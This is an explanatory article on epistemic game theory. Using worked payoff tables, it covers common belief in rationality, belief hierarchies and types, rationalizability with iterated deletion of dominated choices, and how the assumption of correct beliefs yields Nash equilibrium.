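# Correct beliefs and common belief in rationality: which choices survive when players may be wrong about each other's beliefs

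## What does it mean to believe that others are rational, and that they believe it too?

Common belief in rationality is an assumption in game theory about how people reason when each person's outcome depends on what the others do. A player who satisfies it believes that the others choose rationally, believes that they believe this of their own opponents, and so on without end, though any of these beliefs may be wrong. Nash equilibrium, the solution economists use most, also involves players being right about one another's beliefs, and a good deal of the theory of strategic reasoning concerns how much that extra requirement matters.

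A *game* is any situation of this interdependent kind, from chess to price-setting. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, start with a seller who can ask one euro or two for an object and a buyer who can only accept or refuse. Two euros is the better price if the buyer will pay it, but if she won't, the seller loses a sale he might have made at one euro. He therefore has to judge what she will accept before he names a price. A description of a game lists the players, the choices open to each, and a *payoff* to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants that outcome. The description doesn't specify what the players will do, because that depends on what they expect of each other.

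### A game with three choices each

In the game below, Row picks a row and Column picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell. Both players know the whole table.

| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **b** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **c** | 0, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

Row is unsure what Column will do, so he has a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each of d, e and f. The *expected payoff* of a choice is the average of its payoffs weighted by these probabilities, and a choice is *rational* for him if no other choice has a higher expected payoff. If he gives d probability 0.6, e 0.3 and f 0.1, then the expected payoff of a is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, that of b is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.7, and that of c is 0.3, so a is rational. If he moves 0.1 of probability from d to f, the expected payoff of a drops to 1.5 while that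 of b stays at 1.7, so b becomes rational instead.

More generally, write p for the probability he gives to d and q for the probability he gives to f, which leaves 1 − p − q for e. The expected payoffs are:

- a: 3p
- b: 2p + 2q + (1 − p − q) = 1 + p + q
- c: 3q

So a does at least as well as b exactly when 2p ≥ 1 + q. (It then also does at least as well as c, because the condition implies p ≥ q.) For a to be rational, Row must give d a probability of at least 1/2, and 1/2 is enough only if he rules out f. If he rules out e instead, he needs 2/3. The condition for c is the same with d and f swapped, and b is rational for all the beliefs in between. These include both certainty that Column will choose e and an even split between d and f, where b has an expected payoff of 2 and a and c have 1.5 each.

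Similarly, d is rational for Column if she thinks c likely enough, and f is rational if she thinks a likely enough. The threshold is again 1/2 or more, and for beliefs in between she should choose e. When the players are certain of each other's choices, the table shows that Row's best reply is a to d, b to e and c to f, while Column's is f to a, e to b and d to c.

"Rational" here means only that a player's choice fits his beliefs, even if those beliefs are silly. The standard is the same when his opponent is also thinking. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in a 1996 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), treated other people's acts, along with chance events and natural disasters, as "just facts about an uncertain world". Row's choice cannot affect Column's, so Row can only guess what Column will do.

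Every choice in this game is rational for some belief, but other games have choices that no belief makes rational. In an example from Perea's *Tutorial on Epistemic Game Theory* (2018), you choose a colour to wear to a party. Blue is worth 4 to you, green 3, red 2 and yellow 1, but any colour is worth 0 if your friend wears it too. No belief makes yellow rational. If you think the probability that she wears blue is below 1/2, wearing blue is worth more than 2 to you. Otherwise, she wears green with probability at most 1/2, so green is worth at least 1.5. Yellow is never worth more than 1. Believing that you are rational therefore restricts what others can expect of you, because they must rule out yellow even if they don't know what you expect your friend to wear.

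### Beliefs about beliefs

Go back to Row, and suppose he chooses a because he is certain that Column will choose d. Why would she? If he thinks her rational, he must also think that she has some belief for which d is rational, and that means she gives c a probability of at least 1/2. But then why would she expect c from him? Row needs an answer to that as well if he thinks that Column thinks him rational. One set of answers runs as follows:

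1. Row believes that Column will choose d.
2. Row believes that Column believes that Row will choose c.
3. Row believes that Column believes that Row believes that Column will choose f.
4. Row believes that Column believes that Row believes that Column believes that Row will choose a.

Each line gives the reason for the choice in the line above it, because d is the best reply to c, c to f, and f to a. The choice a in line 4 is the best reply to d, which is where Row started, so the cycle repeats without end. This infinite list is a *belief hierarchy*: a player's belief about the other's choice, his belief about her belief, his belief about her belief about his belief, and so on.

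Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, used a cycle like this one in a four-by-four game, but warned that such certainty is unrealistic and that he used it only for exposition. In most hierarchies people might really hold, the beliefs at each level would assign probability to several possibilities.

### Types

Nobody can write out an infinite list, and with spread-out beliefs even the first few levels become unwieldy. The economist John Harsanyi found the way round this in 1967–68, while he was working on games in which players are unsure of each other's payoffs. He gave each player a set of *types*. A type is a label for one whole belief hierarchy, and one specifies it by saying what a player of that type believes about the other player's choice *and type*. Two types for each player are enough for the hierarchy above (r1 and r2 for Row, k1 and k2 for Column):

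| A player of type | is certain that the other chooses | and is of type |
|---|---|---|
| r1 (Row) | d | k1 |
| r2 (Row) | f | k2 |
| k1 (Column) | c | r2 |
| k2 (Column) | a | r1 |

We can recover Row's hierarchy by starting at r1 and following the last column. Row expects d from a Column of type k1, who expects c from a Row of type r2. That Row expects f from a Column of type k2, who expects a from a Row of type r1. The chain then repeats, so the table's four lines give every level of the hierarchy.

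Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, insist that types are "solely" a modelling device. They describe the beliefs people have, including beliefs about beliefs, and Row need not have heard of k1.

The table pairs each choice with a type, and separate beliefs about choices and about types would lose the information in that pairing. Dekel and Siniscalchi show this in a two-by-two coordination game, and it holds here too. Suppose Row thinks d and f are equally likely, and also thinks Column is equally likely to be certain of c or certain of a. We can't tell from this whether he thinks she is rational. He may believe that she chooses d when she expects c and f when she expects a, which is rational in both cases. Or he may believe the reverse, so that when she expects a she chooses d and gets 0, although f would have given her 3. A type's belief therefore has to be a probability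 distribution over choice–type pairs. For example, a third type for Row, r3, could put 1/2 on d with k1 and 1/2 on f with k2. The rational choice for r3 is b.

### The definition, level by level

With types in hand the definition is short. Perea gives it in the following form, which he takes from work by Tan and Werlang in 1988:

- A type expresses *1-fold belief in rationality* if it gives positive probability only to choice–type pairs in which the choice is rational for that type.
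- A type expresses *2-fold belief in rationality* if it gives positive probability only to opponents' types that express 1-fold belief in rationality.
- For any higher number k, a type expresses *k-fold belief in rationality* if it gives positive probability only to opponents' types that express (k − 1)-fold belief.
- A type expresses *common belief in rationality* if it does all of this, for every k.

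Common belief in rationality imposes infinitely many conditions, but for a small table like the one above, they can be checked in finitely many steps. Row's type r1 expects d from k1, and d is rational for k1, who expects c. Row's type r2 expects f from k2, and f is rational for k2, who expects a. The two Column types also expect rational choices, since c is rational for r2 and a is rational for r1. So all four types express 1-fold belief in rationality. Each type assigns probability only to types in the table, so all four also express 2-fold belief and, by the same argument, 3-fold belief and every higher level. A choice is *rationalizable* if it is rational for some type that expresses common belief in rationality. Row's a is rationalizable because it is rational for r1.

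A type can also fail at a higher level. Let r4 be certain that Column chooses d and has type k3, and let k3 be certain that Row chooses c and has type r1. A Row of type r4 believes that Column is rational, since d is the best reply to c. But r1 expects d, and against d, c gives Row 0 while a would give him 3. So a Row of type r4 also believes that Column believes he is irrational. His belief hierarchy differs from that of r1 only from level three, yet it does not express common belief in rationality.

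In an example from *Epistemic foundations of game theory* (Bonanno, 2012), both players choose rationally and each believes that the other does, but neither believes that the other believes that both are choosing rationally. Checking only their choices and their beliefs about each other's rationality would not reveal that common belief in rationality fails.

### Certain, and mistaken

In this literature, believing something without qualification means giving it probability 1. Such a belief can still be false, so it differs from knowledge, which is true by definition.

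Suppose Row is of type r1 and chooses a, while Column is of type k2 and chooses f. Both choose rationally and express common belief in rationality. Row was certain that Column would choose d and that he would get 3, but he gets 0. Column correctly believed that Row was of type r1 and would choose a. The four types allow four pairings of a Row type with a Column type, and if everyone chooses rationally, exactly one player is wrong in each pairing. The player who is right gets 3 and the other gets 0.

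Row can also be wrong about whether Column is rational. Suppose Column is of type k1, so she is certain that Row will choose c, but she chooses f anyway, out of carelessness or spite. Given her belief, this loses her 3. Row was certain that she would choose rationally. His own choice of a was still rational, and his hierarchy still expresses common belief in rationality, because the definition concerns only his beliefs. Common belief in rationality therefore doesn't restrict what players do, so Dekel and Siniscalchi distinguish it from the stronger assumption that players are rational *and* commonly believe it, which does.

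Players in these models are never wrong about their own choices, because Bonanno assumes that a player who makes a choice believes that he is making it. They can be completely wrong about the other player's choice and beliefs.

Older papers often use common *knowledge* of rationality rather than common belief in it. Bonanno shows that the same combinations of choices fit both under a version of rationality without probabilities. In this version, a choice is irrational only if some other choice is better in every case the player thinks possible.

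### Where the question came from

Bernheim and Pearce arrived at the notion of rationalizability independently, and *Econometrica* published their papers back to back in its July 1984 issue. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) asked what one can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and the information they have. Bernheim asked whether rationality alone restricts what players may expect of each other.

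Economists at the time mostly started from equilibrium, which Bernheim thought still needed justifying. One can at least explain equilibrium in a market by supposing that prices adjust until they settle. But a player in a game chooses once, without seeing what the others choose, and nothing in the game pushes him towards an equilibrium. Bernheim argued that repeating the game doesn't help, because players who are aware of the repetition are playing a different and larger game. Players may expect an equilibrium because they agreed on one beforehand or because it stands out, but what stands out depends on psychology. Bernheim borrowed Thomas Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. Natives go to Grand Central Station and tourists go to the Empire State Building, so a native who has to meet a tourist can't tell where to go if each knows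 the other's habit.

Bernheim replaced the assumption of equilibrium with two premises. Players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events, and it is common knowledge that everyone maximises expected payoff given some assessment of those events. A choice is rationalizable if a player can justify it by an endless chain of conjectures consistent with these premises. Bernheim held that rationality alone gives no reason to rule out any rationalizable choice.

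## Which choices survive common belief in rationality alone?

One can show that a choice is rationalizable by producing a belief hierarchy that supports it, but showing that a choice isn't rationalizable would require checking infinitely many hierarchies. A simple procedure finds the rationalizable choices without constructing or checking any hierarchies. It first deletes from the game's table every choice that is rational for no belief. It then deletes every choice that is rational for no belief about the remaining choices, and repeats this step until a round deletes nothing.

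The central theorem about common belief in rationality is that the choices that survive it are exactly the rationalizable ones. Tan and Werlang's *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games* (1988) proved this level by level from belief hierarchies. Dekel and Siniscalchi credit the theorem to both that paper and Brandenburger and Dekel's *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (1987). The theorem is useful when we don't know what the players believe, because if we knew a player's belief hierarchy, we could work out his best choice directly.

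### A game with one solution

In this game Row has three choices and Column has two.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **M** | 1, 4 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

M gives Row a payoff of 1 whatever Column does. If Row thinks L is at least as likely as R, his expected payoff from T is at least 1.5, and if he thinks R is more likely, his expected payoff from B is above 1.5. No belief makes M rational, so it is deleted in round one. Both of Column's choices survive this round. L gives her a payoff of 4 against M and 0 otherwise, so it is rational if she assigns M a probability of at least 1/5, and R is rational if she assigns M a probability of at most 1/5.

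With M gone, L gives Column a payoff of 0 and R gives her 1 whatever Row does, so we delete L in round two. Against R, T gives Row a payoff of 0 and B gives him 3, so we delete T in round three, which leaves only B and R.

Each round uses one more level of belief. Row avoids M if he is rational. Column chooses R if she is rational and believes that Row is. Row chooses B if he is rational, believes that Column is, and believes that she believes he is rational.

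Under common belief in rationality, Row can have only one belief hierarchy in this game. He is certain that Column will choose R, certain that she is certain that he will choose B, and so on. He therefore believes that she is right about his beliefs, and she is right if she also expresses common belief in rationality. We don't need to assume correct beliefs here, because each player has only one possible hierarchy.

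### Why the procedure works

The first direction of the theorem is that a player who is rational and expresses common belief in rationality never picks a deleted choice. His choice survives round one because he is rational. He also believes that his opponents are rational, so he gives positive probability only to choices of theirs that survive round one. His own choice is therefore rational for a belief about round-one survivors, so it survives round two. He also believes that his opponents are rational and believe in their own opponents' rationality, so by the same argument his choice survives round three, and so on.

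Tan and Werlang show that a rational player who expresses belief in rationality up to level k makes a choice that survives k + 1 rounds of deletion. (They write "knowledge" for belief with probability 1.) In a finite table the deletions eventually stop, so a finite number of levels is always enough to rule out every choice that would be deleted.

To prove the other direction, we start with the choices that remain when the procedure stops. Each is rational for some belief about the other players' remaining choices, since otherwise there would be another round. We create one type for each remaining choice. The type for a choice x holds a belief that makes x rational, and it pairs each opponent's choice y that it considers possible with the type for y. Each type therefore believes that its opponents choose rationally and that their types are also among those we created. By the argument used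 for r1, r2, k1 and k2 in the three-by-three game, all these types express common belief in rationality, so every remaining choice is rationalizable.

In that three-by-three game, the procedure deletes no choices. The choices a, d, c and f justify one another in the circle that Row's belief hierarchy followed, and b and e are best replies to each other. All six choices are therefore rationalizable, and any of the nine cells can be the outcome even if both players are rational and express common belief in rationality.

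Brandenburger and Dekel call a self-supporting collection like this a *best reply set*. It contains some choices for each player, and each choice is rational for some belief that the opponents choose from the set. The choices a, c, d and f form one best reply set, and b and e form another. Any union of best reply sets is also a best reply set, and the largest one contains exactly the rationalizable choices.

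A table of types may yield only one of these smaller sets. The types r1, r2, k1 and k2 lead only to a, c, d and f, although b and e are also rationalizable. An analyst who uses a short table therefore makes an extra assumption, that the players rule out every belief hierarchy that isn't in it. Dekel and Siniscalchi show that under any such assumption, the choices of rational players with common belief in rationality form a best reply set. An analyst who doesn't know which assumption holds has to allow for all of these sets, and so for every rationalizable choice.

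Each round compares a choice only with those still in the table, but in a finite game, comparing it with the deleted choices as well would not change which one is best. The best reply to a belief about the remaining choices was already the best reply to that belief in every earlier round, so no round can have deleted it.

With infinitely many choices there may be no best reply, and then the argument fails. Apt's *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* gives the example of two firms with no costs that can each charge any price above 0 and up to 100. The cheaper firm sells 100 − p units at its price p, and firms with equal prices split the market. If the rival charges more than 50, the best price is 50. If the rival charges 50 or less, no price is best, because a firm that undercuts its rival could always earn more by undercutting slightly less. So only 50 survives the first round.

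Pearce's and Bernheim's definitions then give different results. In Pearce's, the firms compare 50 only with prices that have not been deleted, so 50 survives. In Bernheim's, they can also consider deleted prices such as 49. Against a rival charging 50, a price of 49 earns 49 × 51 = 2,499, while matching the rival earns 1,250, so no price survives. Apt shows that the two definitions agree in finite games, where the order of deletion makes no difference either.

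### Pearce's lemma

A lemma of Pearce's lets us determine whether a choice is rational for some belief without going through all of the player's possible beliefs. A *mixture* is a lottery over a player's own choices with fixed probabilities. A choice or mixture *strictly dominates* another choice if it has a higher expected payoff whatever the opponents do. The lemma is that a choice is rational for no belief exactly when some choice or mixture strictly dominates it.

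In the game with rows T, M and B, the even mixture of T and B has an expected payoff of 1.5 against either column, so it strictly dominates M. Neither T nor B dominates M alone, since each gives 0 against one of the columns. In the party game, a coin toss between blue and green likewise strictly dominates yellow, because its expected payoff is at least 1.5 whatever your friend wears, while yellow's is at most 1.

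One direction of the lemma is easy to prove. If a mixture beats x against everything the opponents might do, it also has a higher expected payoff than x under any belief. That expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of the choices in the mixture, so at least one of those choices beats x under that belief. Row therefore never needs to randomize to do better than M. Whatever he believes, T or B is better than M, though which of them is better depends on the belief.

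The other direction is surprising, because x might lose to different choices under different beliefs without losing to any one mixture under all of them. Pearce ruled this out with an argument about zero-sum games, as Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, recounts. It can run as follows. Suppose x is rational for no belief. Imagine that Row names a mixture σ and an adversary names a belief β, and that the adversary pays Row the amount by which σ beats x under β. Write u for Row's expected payoff. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games gives

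max over σ of min over β of [u(σ, β) − u(x, β)] = min over β of max over σ of [u(σ, β) − u(x, β)].

On the right-hand side, the adversary names a belief first. Row can then always do better than x, because x isn't rational for that belief. So the right-hand side is positive, and the left-hand side must be too. On the left, Row goes first, so he has a single mixture that beats x under every belief and therefore strictly dominates it. For M, the adversary does best by naming the even split between L and R, under which M falls short by 0.5. The even mixture of T and B guarantees Row the same 0.5.

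*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) instead gives a geometrical proof, which it calls more intuitive. It plots each of Row's choices as a point, with the payoff against L on the horizontal axis and the payoff against R on the vertical. T is at (3, 0), B is at (0, 3), and their mixtures fill the line between them. M, at (1, 1), lies below that line, so some mixture dominates it. If M's payoff were 2 against each column, M would lie above the line and no mixture would dominate it. There would then be a line through M with both T and B below it, and its slope would correspond to a belief for which M is rational. One such belief gives equal probability to L and R, since M would then have an expected payoff of 2, and T and B 1.5 each.

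With two columns, a dominating mixture never needs more than two choices. *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024) proves a tight bound on how many choices it needs in general games. In later rounds, one can look for the mixture among the choices still in the table. *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies* (2026) proves that this works even when the procedure also deletes mixtures.

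Dekel and Siniscalchi trace the lemma to Gale and Sherman in 1950, long before the concept of rationalizability existed. Pearce proved it for finite games, and Zimper extended it to many games with infinitely many choices, such as those where a player can pick any number in a closed interval.

The word "strictly" matters because a weakly dominated choice can survive. Bernheim describes a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive integer. The lower number wins 1 from the higher, and equal numbers win nothing. Naming 1 is never worse than naming 7 and sometimes better, so 1 weakly dominates 7. Yet 7 is rational for someone who is certain that the other will name 8, which is rational for someone who is certain of 9, and so on. The chain continues forever without returning to its start, and every choice in it is rational, so 7 is rationalizable. Bernheim found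 this troubling, but he didn't think that choosing 7 was strictly irrational. It seems implausible, though, to be so certain that the other player won't name a low number.

### Three or more players

Everything so far holds for two players. With three, it depends on whether a player may believe that her opponents' choices are correlated. Brandenburger and Dekel use the game below to show how much this can matter. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A, B or C. Payoffs are listed in player order.

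| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U, L** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 1, 1, 0 |
| **U, R** | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **D, L** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| **D, R** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 0, 0, 1 |

For player 3, A is a bet on U, C is a bet on D, and B is a bet that the other two players will match, with either U and L or D and R. If she assigns probability 1/2 to each match, her expected payoff is 0.7 from B and 0.5 from either A or C, so B is rational.

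Now suppose she has to treat their choices as independent, with probability u for U and l for L. The probability of a match is ul + (1 − u)(1 − l). This is a weighted average of u and 1 − u, so it is at most the larger of the two. B is worth 0.7 times the probability of a match, while the better of A and C is worth the larger of u and 1 − u. So B is not rational under any independent belief.

If we delete B, only U, L and A survive. Against either A or C, player 1 gets 1 from U and 0 from D, and player 2 gets 1 from L and 0 from R. Player 3 then expects U and chooses A. If correlated beliefs are allowed, every choice survives. Player 1 may expect B and think L and R equally likely, in which case U and D are worth 1 each, and player 2 may reason in the same way. A is rational for player 3 if she expects U, and C is rational if she expects D.

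A mixture of A and C would need a weight above 0.7 on A to do better than B against U and L, and a weight above 0.7 on C to do better than B against D and R, so no such mixture strictly dominates B. With three or more players, Pearce's lemma therefore holds only if beliefs may be correlated. If beliefs must be independent, the procedure can delete choices that are not strictly dominated.

Bernheim and Pearce both required independence in their original definitions. Bernheim thought correlation "nonsensical" in a game where players choose separately, since neither choice can affect the other. If the players can communicate, he argued, the description of the game should include that communication. But a belief can be correlated even when the choices have no influence on each other. In Schelling's example of the meeting in New York, an onlooker might know that the two people are either both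 natives or both tourists, but not which. She should then think it likely that both will go to Grand Central Station or both to the Empire State Building, although they have never spoken. Brandenburger and Dekel think that independence is a suitable assumption in a laboratory, where the players sit in separate rooms and the experimenter has described any signals they share. They prefer to allow correlated beliefs where players may be reacting to common signals that the game leaves out.

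Tan and Werlang show that common belief in rationality alone leads to the correlated version, which is also the result of repeatedly deleting strictly dominated choices. Bernheim and Pearce's version also requires common belief that every player treats the others' choices as independent. The correlated version therefore better matches the idea of assuming only that players are rational, believe that the others are, and so on.

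Brandenburger and Dekel take it as established that common knowledge of rationality leads to rationalizability. They prove that each version of rationalizability gives the same payoffs as a matching form of a posteriori equilibrium, in which players may have different prior probabilities.

### Rationalizable choices without common belief

Players can also arrive at rationalizable choices without common belief in rationality. Zambrano (2007), in *Epistemic conditions for rationalizability*, gives conditions under which they must, and these don't require players to hold any beliefs about anyone's rationality. Take a set of choices for each player and a group of situations in which the players choose only from these sets, where every choice in the sets occurs in at least one situation. If everyone in these situations is rational and is certain that the others choose from their sets, then all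 the choices are rationalizable. This is because each choice is rational for some belief that the others choose from their sets, so the sets together form a best reply set.

Zambrano illustrates this with a game between Ann, who picks the row, and Bob, who picks the column.

| | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 |

Ann thinks c and d are equally likely and chooses C, which is worth 1.5 to her. Bob gives C probability 1/3 and D probability 2/3, and chooses c, which is worth 1 to him, while d is worth 2/3. Half of the probability he gives to D is on an Ann who thinks c, d and e are equally likely. For that Ann, D is worth 1/3 and C would be worth 4/3. Bob therefore gives probability 1/3 to Ann being irrational, so even 1-fold belief in rationality fails. C and c are still rationalizable, because both players are rational and certain that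 play will stay within C, D, c and d. The same is true in the other situations that Zambrano's condition covers.

The conditions of a second result of Zambrano's have to hold in only one situation. Each player has a list of the opponents' choices that the player thinks possible. If everyone is certain of the payoffs, that all the players are rational, and that no player thinks any choice possible that is not on that player's list, then all the choices on the lists are rationalizable, and so are the choices the players make. This holds for any number of players. The independent version follows if everyone is also certain that all the players treat their opponents' choices as independent.

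These conditions don't require infinitely many levels of belief in rationality, but they are not clearly weaker than common belief in rationality, and Zambrano doesn't present them as weaker. Players must be right about the range of each other's choices or the range of each other's beliefs. Bernheim and Pearce introduced rationalizability because they were unhappy with assumptions of this kind, although being right about a range is a much weaker requirement than being right about the exact choice.

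Players might learn a range from experience. In 1991 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied players who gradually stop expecting choices that nobody has made for a long time, and who eventually choose only near-best replies to what they still expect. These players come to make rationalizable choices, even if they know nothing about one another's payoffs or rationality. Zambrano's explanation is that they have learned which choices to expect and reply to them nearly as well as they can. This is simpler than the explanation of other theorists, who had read results like this as showing how rationality becomes common knowledge over time.

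## What does it add to assume that others are right about your beliefs?

In the three-by-three game, common belief in rationality allows Row to choose a, but only if he thinks that Column is wrong about what he believes. These were the payoffs:

| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **b** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **c** | 0, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

Perea (2007), in *A one-person doxastic characterization of Nash strategies*, took this game from a textbook by Roger Myerson and compared the belief hierarchy behind a with one that supports b. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".)

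| | Behind a | Behind b |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Row expects Column to choose | d | e |
| 2. Row thinks Column expects him to choose | c | b |
| 3. Row thinks Column thinks he expects her to choose | f | e |
| 4. Row thinks Column thinks he thinks she expects him to choose | a | b |

Lines 1 and 3 are both about what Row expects from Column. In the hierarchy behind a, he expects d but believes that she thinks he expects f, so at the third level he believes she is wrong about him. In the hierarchy behind b, he expects e and believes that she thinks he expects e.

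Row can't avoid this by spreading his beliefs over several possibilities. If he gives d probability p and f probability q, then a is rational only if 2p ≥ 1 + q, and c is rational only if 2q ≥ 1 + p. Adding the two conditions gives p + q ≥ 2, but p + q is at most 1, so no belief makes both a and c rational.

Now suppose that a is rational for Row, that he believes Column is rational, and that he believes she believes he is rational. He then gives d a probability of at least 1/2. A rational Column chooses d only if she gives c a probability of at least 1/2. If she believes Row is rational, she thinks he would choose c only if his belief made c rational. Row's actual belief makes a rational, so it doesn't make c rational. He must therefore give a probability of at least 1/2 to Column giving a probability of at least 1/2 to his holding a belief he doesn't hold. The same argument applies to c,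 and to Column's choices d and f.

### Simple belief hierarchies

The *correct beliefs assumption* rules out hierarchies of this kind. In the type-based definition that Perea (2015) gives in *Mini-course on Epistemic Game Theory Lecture 2*, a player believes that his opponent is right about his beliefs if he gives positive probability only to types of hers that are certain of his actual type. She may still be wrong about him, because the condition restricts only what he believes. He also need not believe that she is right about his choice, because a type doesn't specify what a player does.

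The assumption is closely tied to *simple belief hierarchies*, in which the same two probability distributions, σ₁ over Row's choices and σ₂ over Column's, recur at every level. Row's belief about Column's choice is σ₂. He is certain that her belief about his choice is σ₁, certain that she is certain that his belief about her choice is σ₂, and so on. The hierarchy behind b is simple, because σ₁ assigns probability 1 to b and σ₂ assigns probability 1 to e throughout. The hierarchy behind a isn't, because it alternates between d and f where σ₂ should stay the same.

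With two players, Row has a simple hierarchy exactly when two things hold:

- he believes that Column is right about his beliefs;
- he believes that she believes that he is right about hers.

A simple hierarchy has both properties. To prove the converse, suppose that Row has both but thinks that Column could be either of two types, k or k′. By the first property, a Column of type k is certain of Row's actual type. She is therefore certain that he is unsure whether she is k or k′, so she doesn't believe that he is right about her beliefs, which contradicts the second property. Row must therefore be certain of a single type for Column, and that type must be certain of Row's type. His hierarchy is then simple, because the same two beliefs repeat at every level: his belief about her choice and the belief he ascribes to her about his.

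Perea (2007) shows that both properties are necessary, using an example in which one player is unsure of the other's type. The payoffs below fit his example and describe a game of matching pennies in which Row wins if the coins match, Column wins if they differ, and either player can stay out.

| | heads | tails | out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **heads** | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **tails** | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
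| **out** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose Column thinks it equally likely that Row is certain of heads and chooses heads, or is certain of tails and chooses tails, and each of these Row types is certain that she holds exactly this belief. Heads and tails are then each worth 1.5 to her, and staying out is worth nothing. Column and both Row types express common belief in rationality. Column believes that Row is right about her beliefs, but she also believes that he thinks she is unsure about his. A Row who is certain of heads thinks that Column is unsure about his beliefs, but he believes that she believes he is right about hers. Both players can rationally choose heads.

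Under a simple hierarchy with common belief in rationality, both players must stay out. If σ₁ gave heads positive probability, heads would have to be optimal for Row, so σ₂ would give heads at least 2/3. Heads would then have to be optimal for Column, which requires σ₁ to give tails at least as much probability as heads. But then tails would also have to be optimal for Row, so σ₂ would have to give tails at least 2/3, which is impossible because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. The same argument rules out tails for Row. Column therefore expects him to stay out, so she should too.

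### How Nash equilibrium follows

John Nash's 1950 definition of equilibrium allows players to use mixtures. In a Nash equilibrium, every choice with positive probability in a player's mixture is optimal against the other players' mixtures. Nash thought of players who randomize. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, this makes sense in matching pennies, where a predictable player loses, but less sense in a game where both players want to reveal their choices in advance. Epistemic game theorists now usually read the probabilities as beliefs. On this reading, a pair of beliefs (σ₁, σ₂) is a Nash equilibrium if σ₁ gives positive probability only to Row's choices that are optimal against σ₂, and σ₂ only to Column's choices that are optimal against σ₁.

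For the main two-player result, suppose Row has a simple hierarchy built from σ₁ and σ₂ and expresses common belief in rationality.

1. He believes that Column is rational and that her belief about his choice is σ₁. So every choice to which σ₂ gives positive probability is optimal against σ₁.
2. He believes that she believes he is rational, and that she believes his belief about her choice is σ₂. So every choice to which σ₁ gives positive probability is optimal against σ₂.

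Together these define a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if (σ₁, σ₂) is a Nash equilibrium, we can give each player a single type that holds the corresponding belief. Each type then believes that the other player is rational, and since there are no other types in the table, both express common belief in rationality.

The proof uses only two levels of belief in rationality. The higher levels hold automatically in a simple hierarchy because they repeat these two. In *Correct and Symmetric Beliefs in Standard Games*, Perea (2025) still presents Nash equilibrium as the result of combining a simple hierarchy with common belief in rationality, then turns to a weaker requirement, symmetric beliefs.

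In the three-by-three game, suppose σ₁ gave positive probability to a in some equilibrium. Then a would be optimal against σ₂, which requires σ₂ to give positive probability to d. So d would be optimal against σ₁, which requires σ₁ to give positive probability to c. Then c would also be optimal against σ₂, but no belief makes both a and c optimal. The same argument, with the choices swapped, rules out c. So σ₁ gives b probability 1, and Column's only best reply to b is e. Of the nine cells that common belief in rationality allowed, only (b, e) remains.

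Both distributions in this result describe Row's state of mind. σ₂ is what he expects of Column, and σ₁ is what he thinks she expects of him. Column's actual beliefs may be different. Perea illustrates this with a coordination game, which we can think of as two drivers each choosing a side of the road. One may have a simple hierarchy in which everyone expects left, while the other has one in which everyone expects right. Each is then mistakenly certain that the other is right about his beliefs.

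### Nash choices

A *Nash choice* is a choice that is optimal against the beliefs in some Nash equilibrium. These are exactly the choices a player can rationally make if he has a simple hierarchy and expresses common belief in rationality. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, so every player in such a game has at least one Nash choice.

A Nash choice may have probability zero in every equilibrium. Perea's 2007 paper gives a two-by-two example, and Perea (2016), in *Mini-course on Epistemic Game Theory Lecture 2*, gives payoffs for it:

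| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

If Column is certain of bottom, both of her choices are worth 0 to her, so any belief about what she will do is consistent with her being rational. Suppose Row thinks left and right are equally likely. Top and bottom are then both worth 1 to him, so these beliefs form an equilibrium in which top is also optimal. That makes top a Nash choice, even though no equilibrium gives it positive probability. If σ₁ gave top positive probability, Column's only optimal choice would be right, and against right, Row should choose bottom.

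If Row chooses top in this game, he believes Column is right about his beliefs but wrong about his choice. He thinks she is certain he will choose bottom, which would be just as rational for him as top. Counting only the choices that have positive probability in some equilibrium would therefore exclude top, even though the correct beliefs assumption allows it.

Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, use "Nash strategy" more narrowly than Perea uses "Nash choice", for a choice that belongs to a pure-strategy equilibrium. Ordinary matching pennies has no such equilibrium, so neither player has a Nash strategy, although heads and tails are both Nash choices in Perea's sense.

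An option can look sensible and still not be a Nash choice. In a variant of the party game, your payoffs are as before, and your friend values the colours as you do but gets 5 if you both wear the same one. Common belief in rationality allows you to wear blue, green or red. In the only equilibrium, you expect her to wear blue with probability 2/3 and green with probability 1/3, and you think she considers you equally likely to wear green or red. Green and red then each give you an expected payoff of 2, but blue gives you only 4/3, so blue is not a Nash choice.

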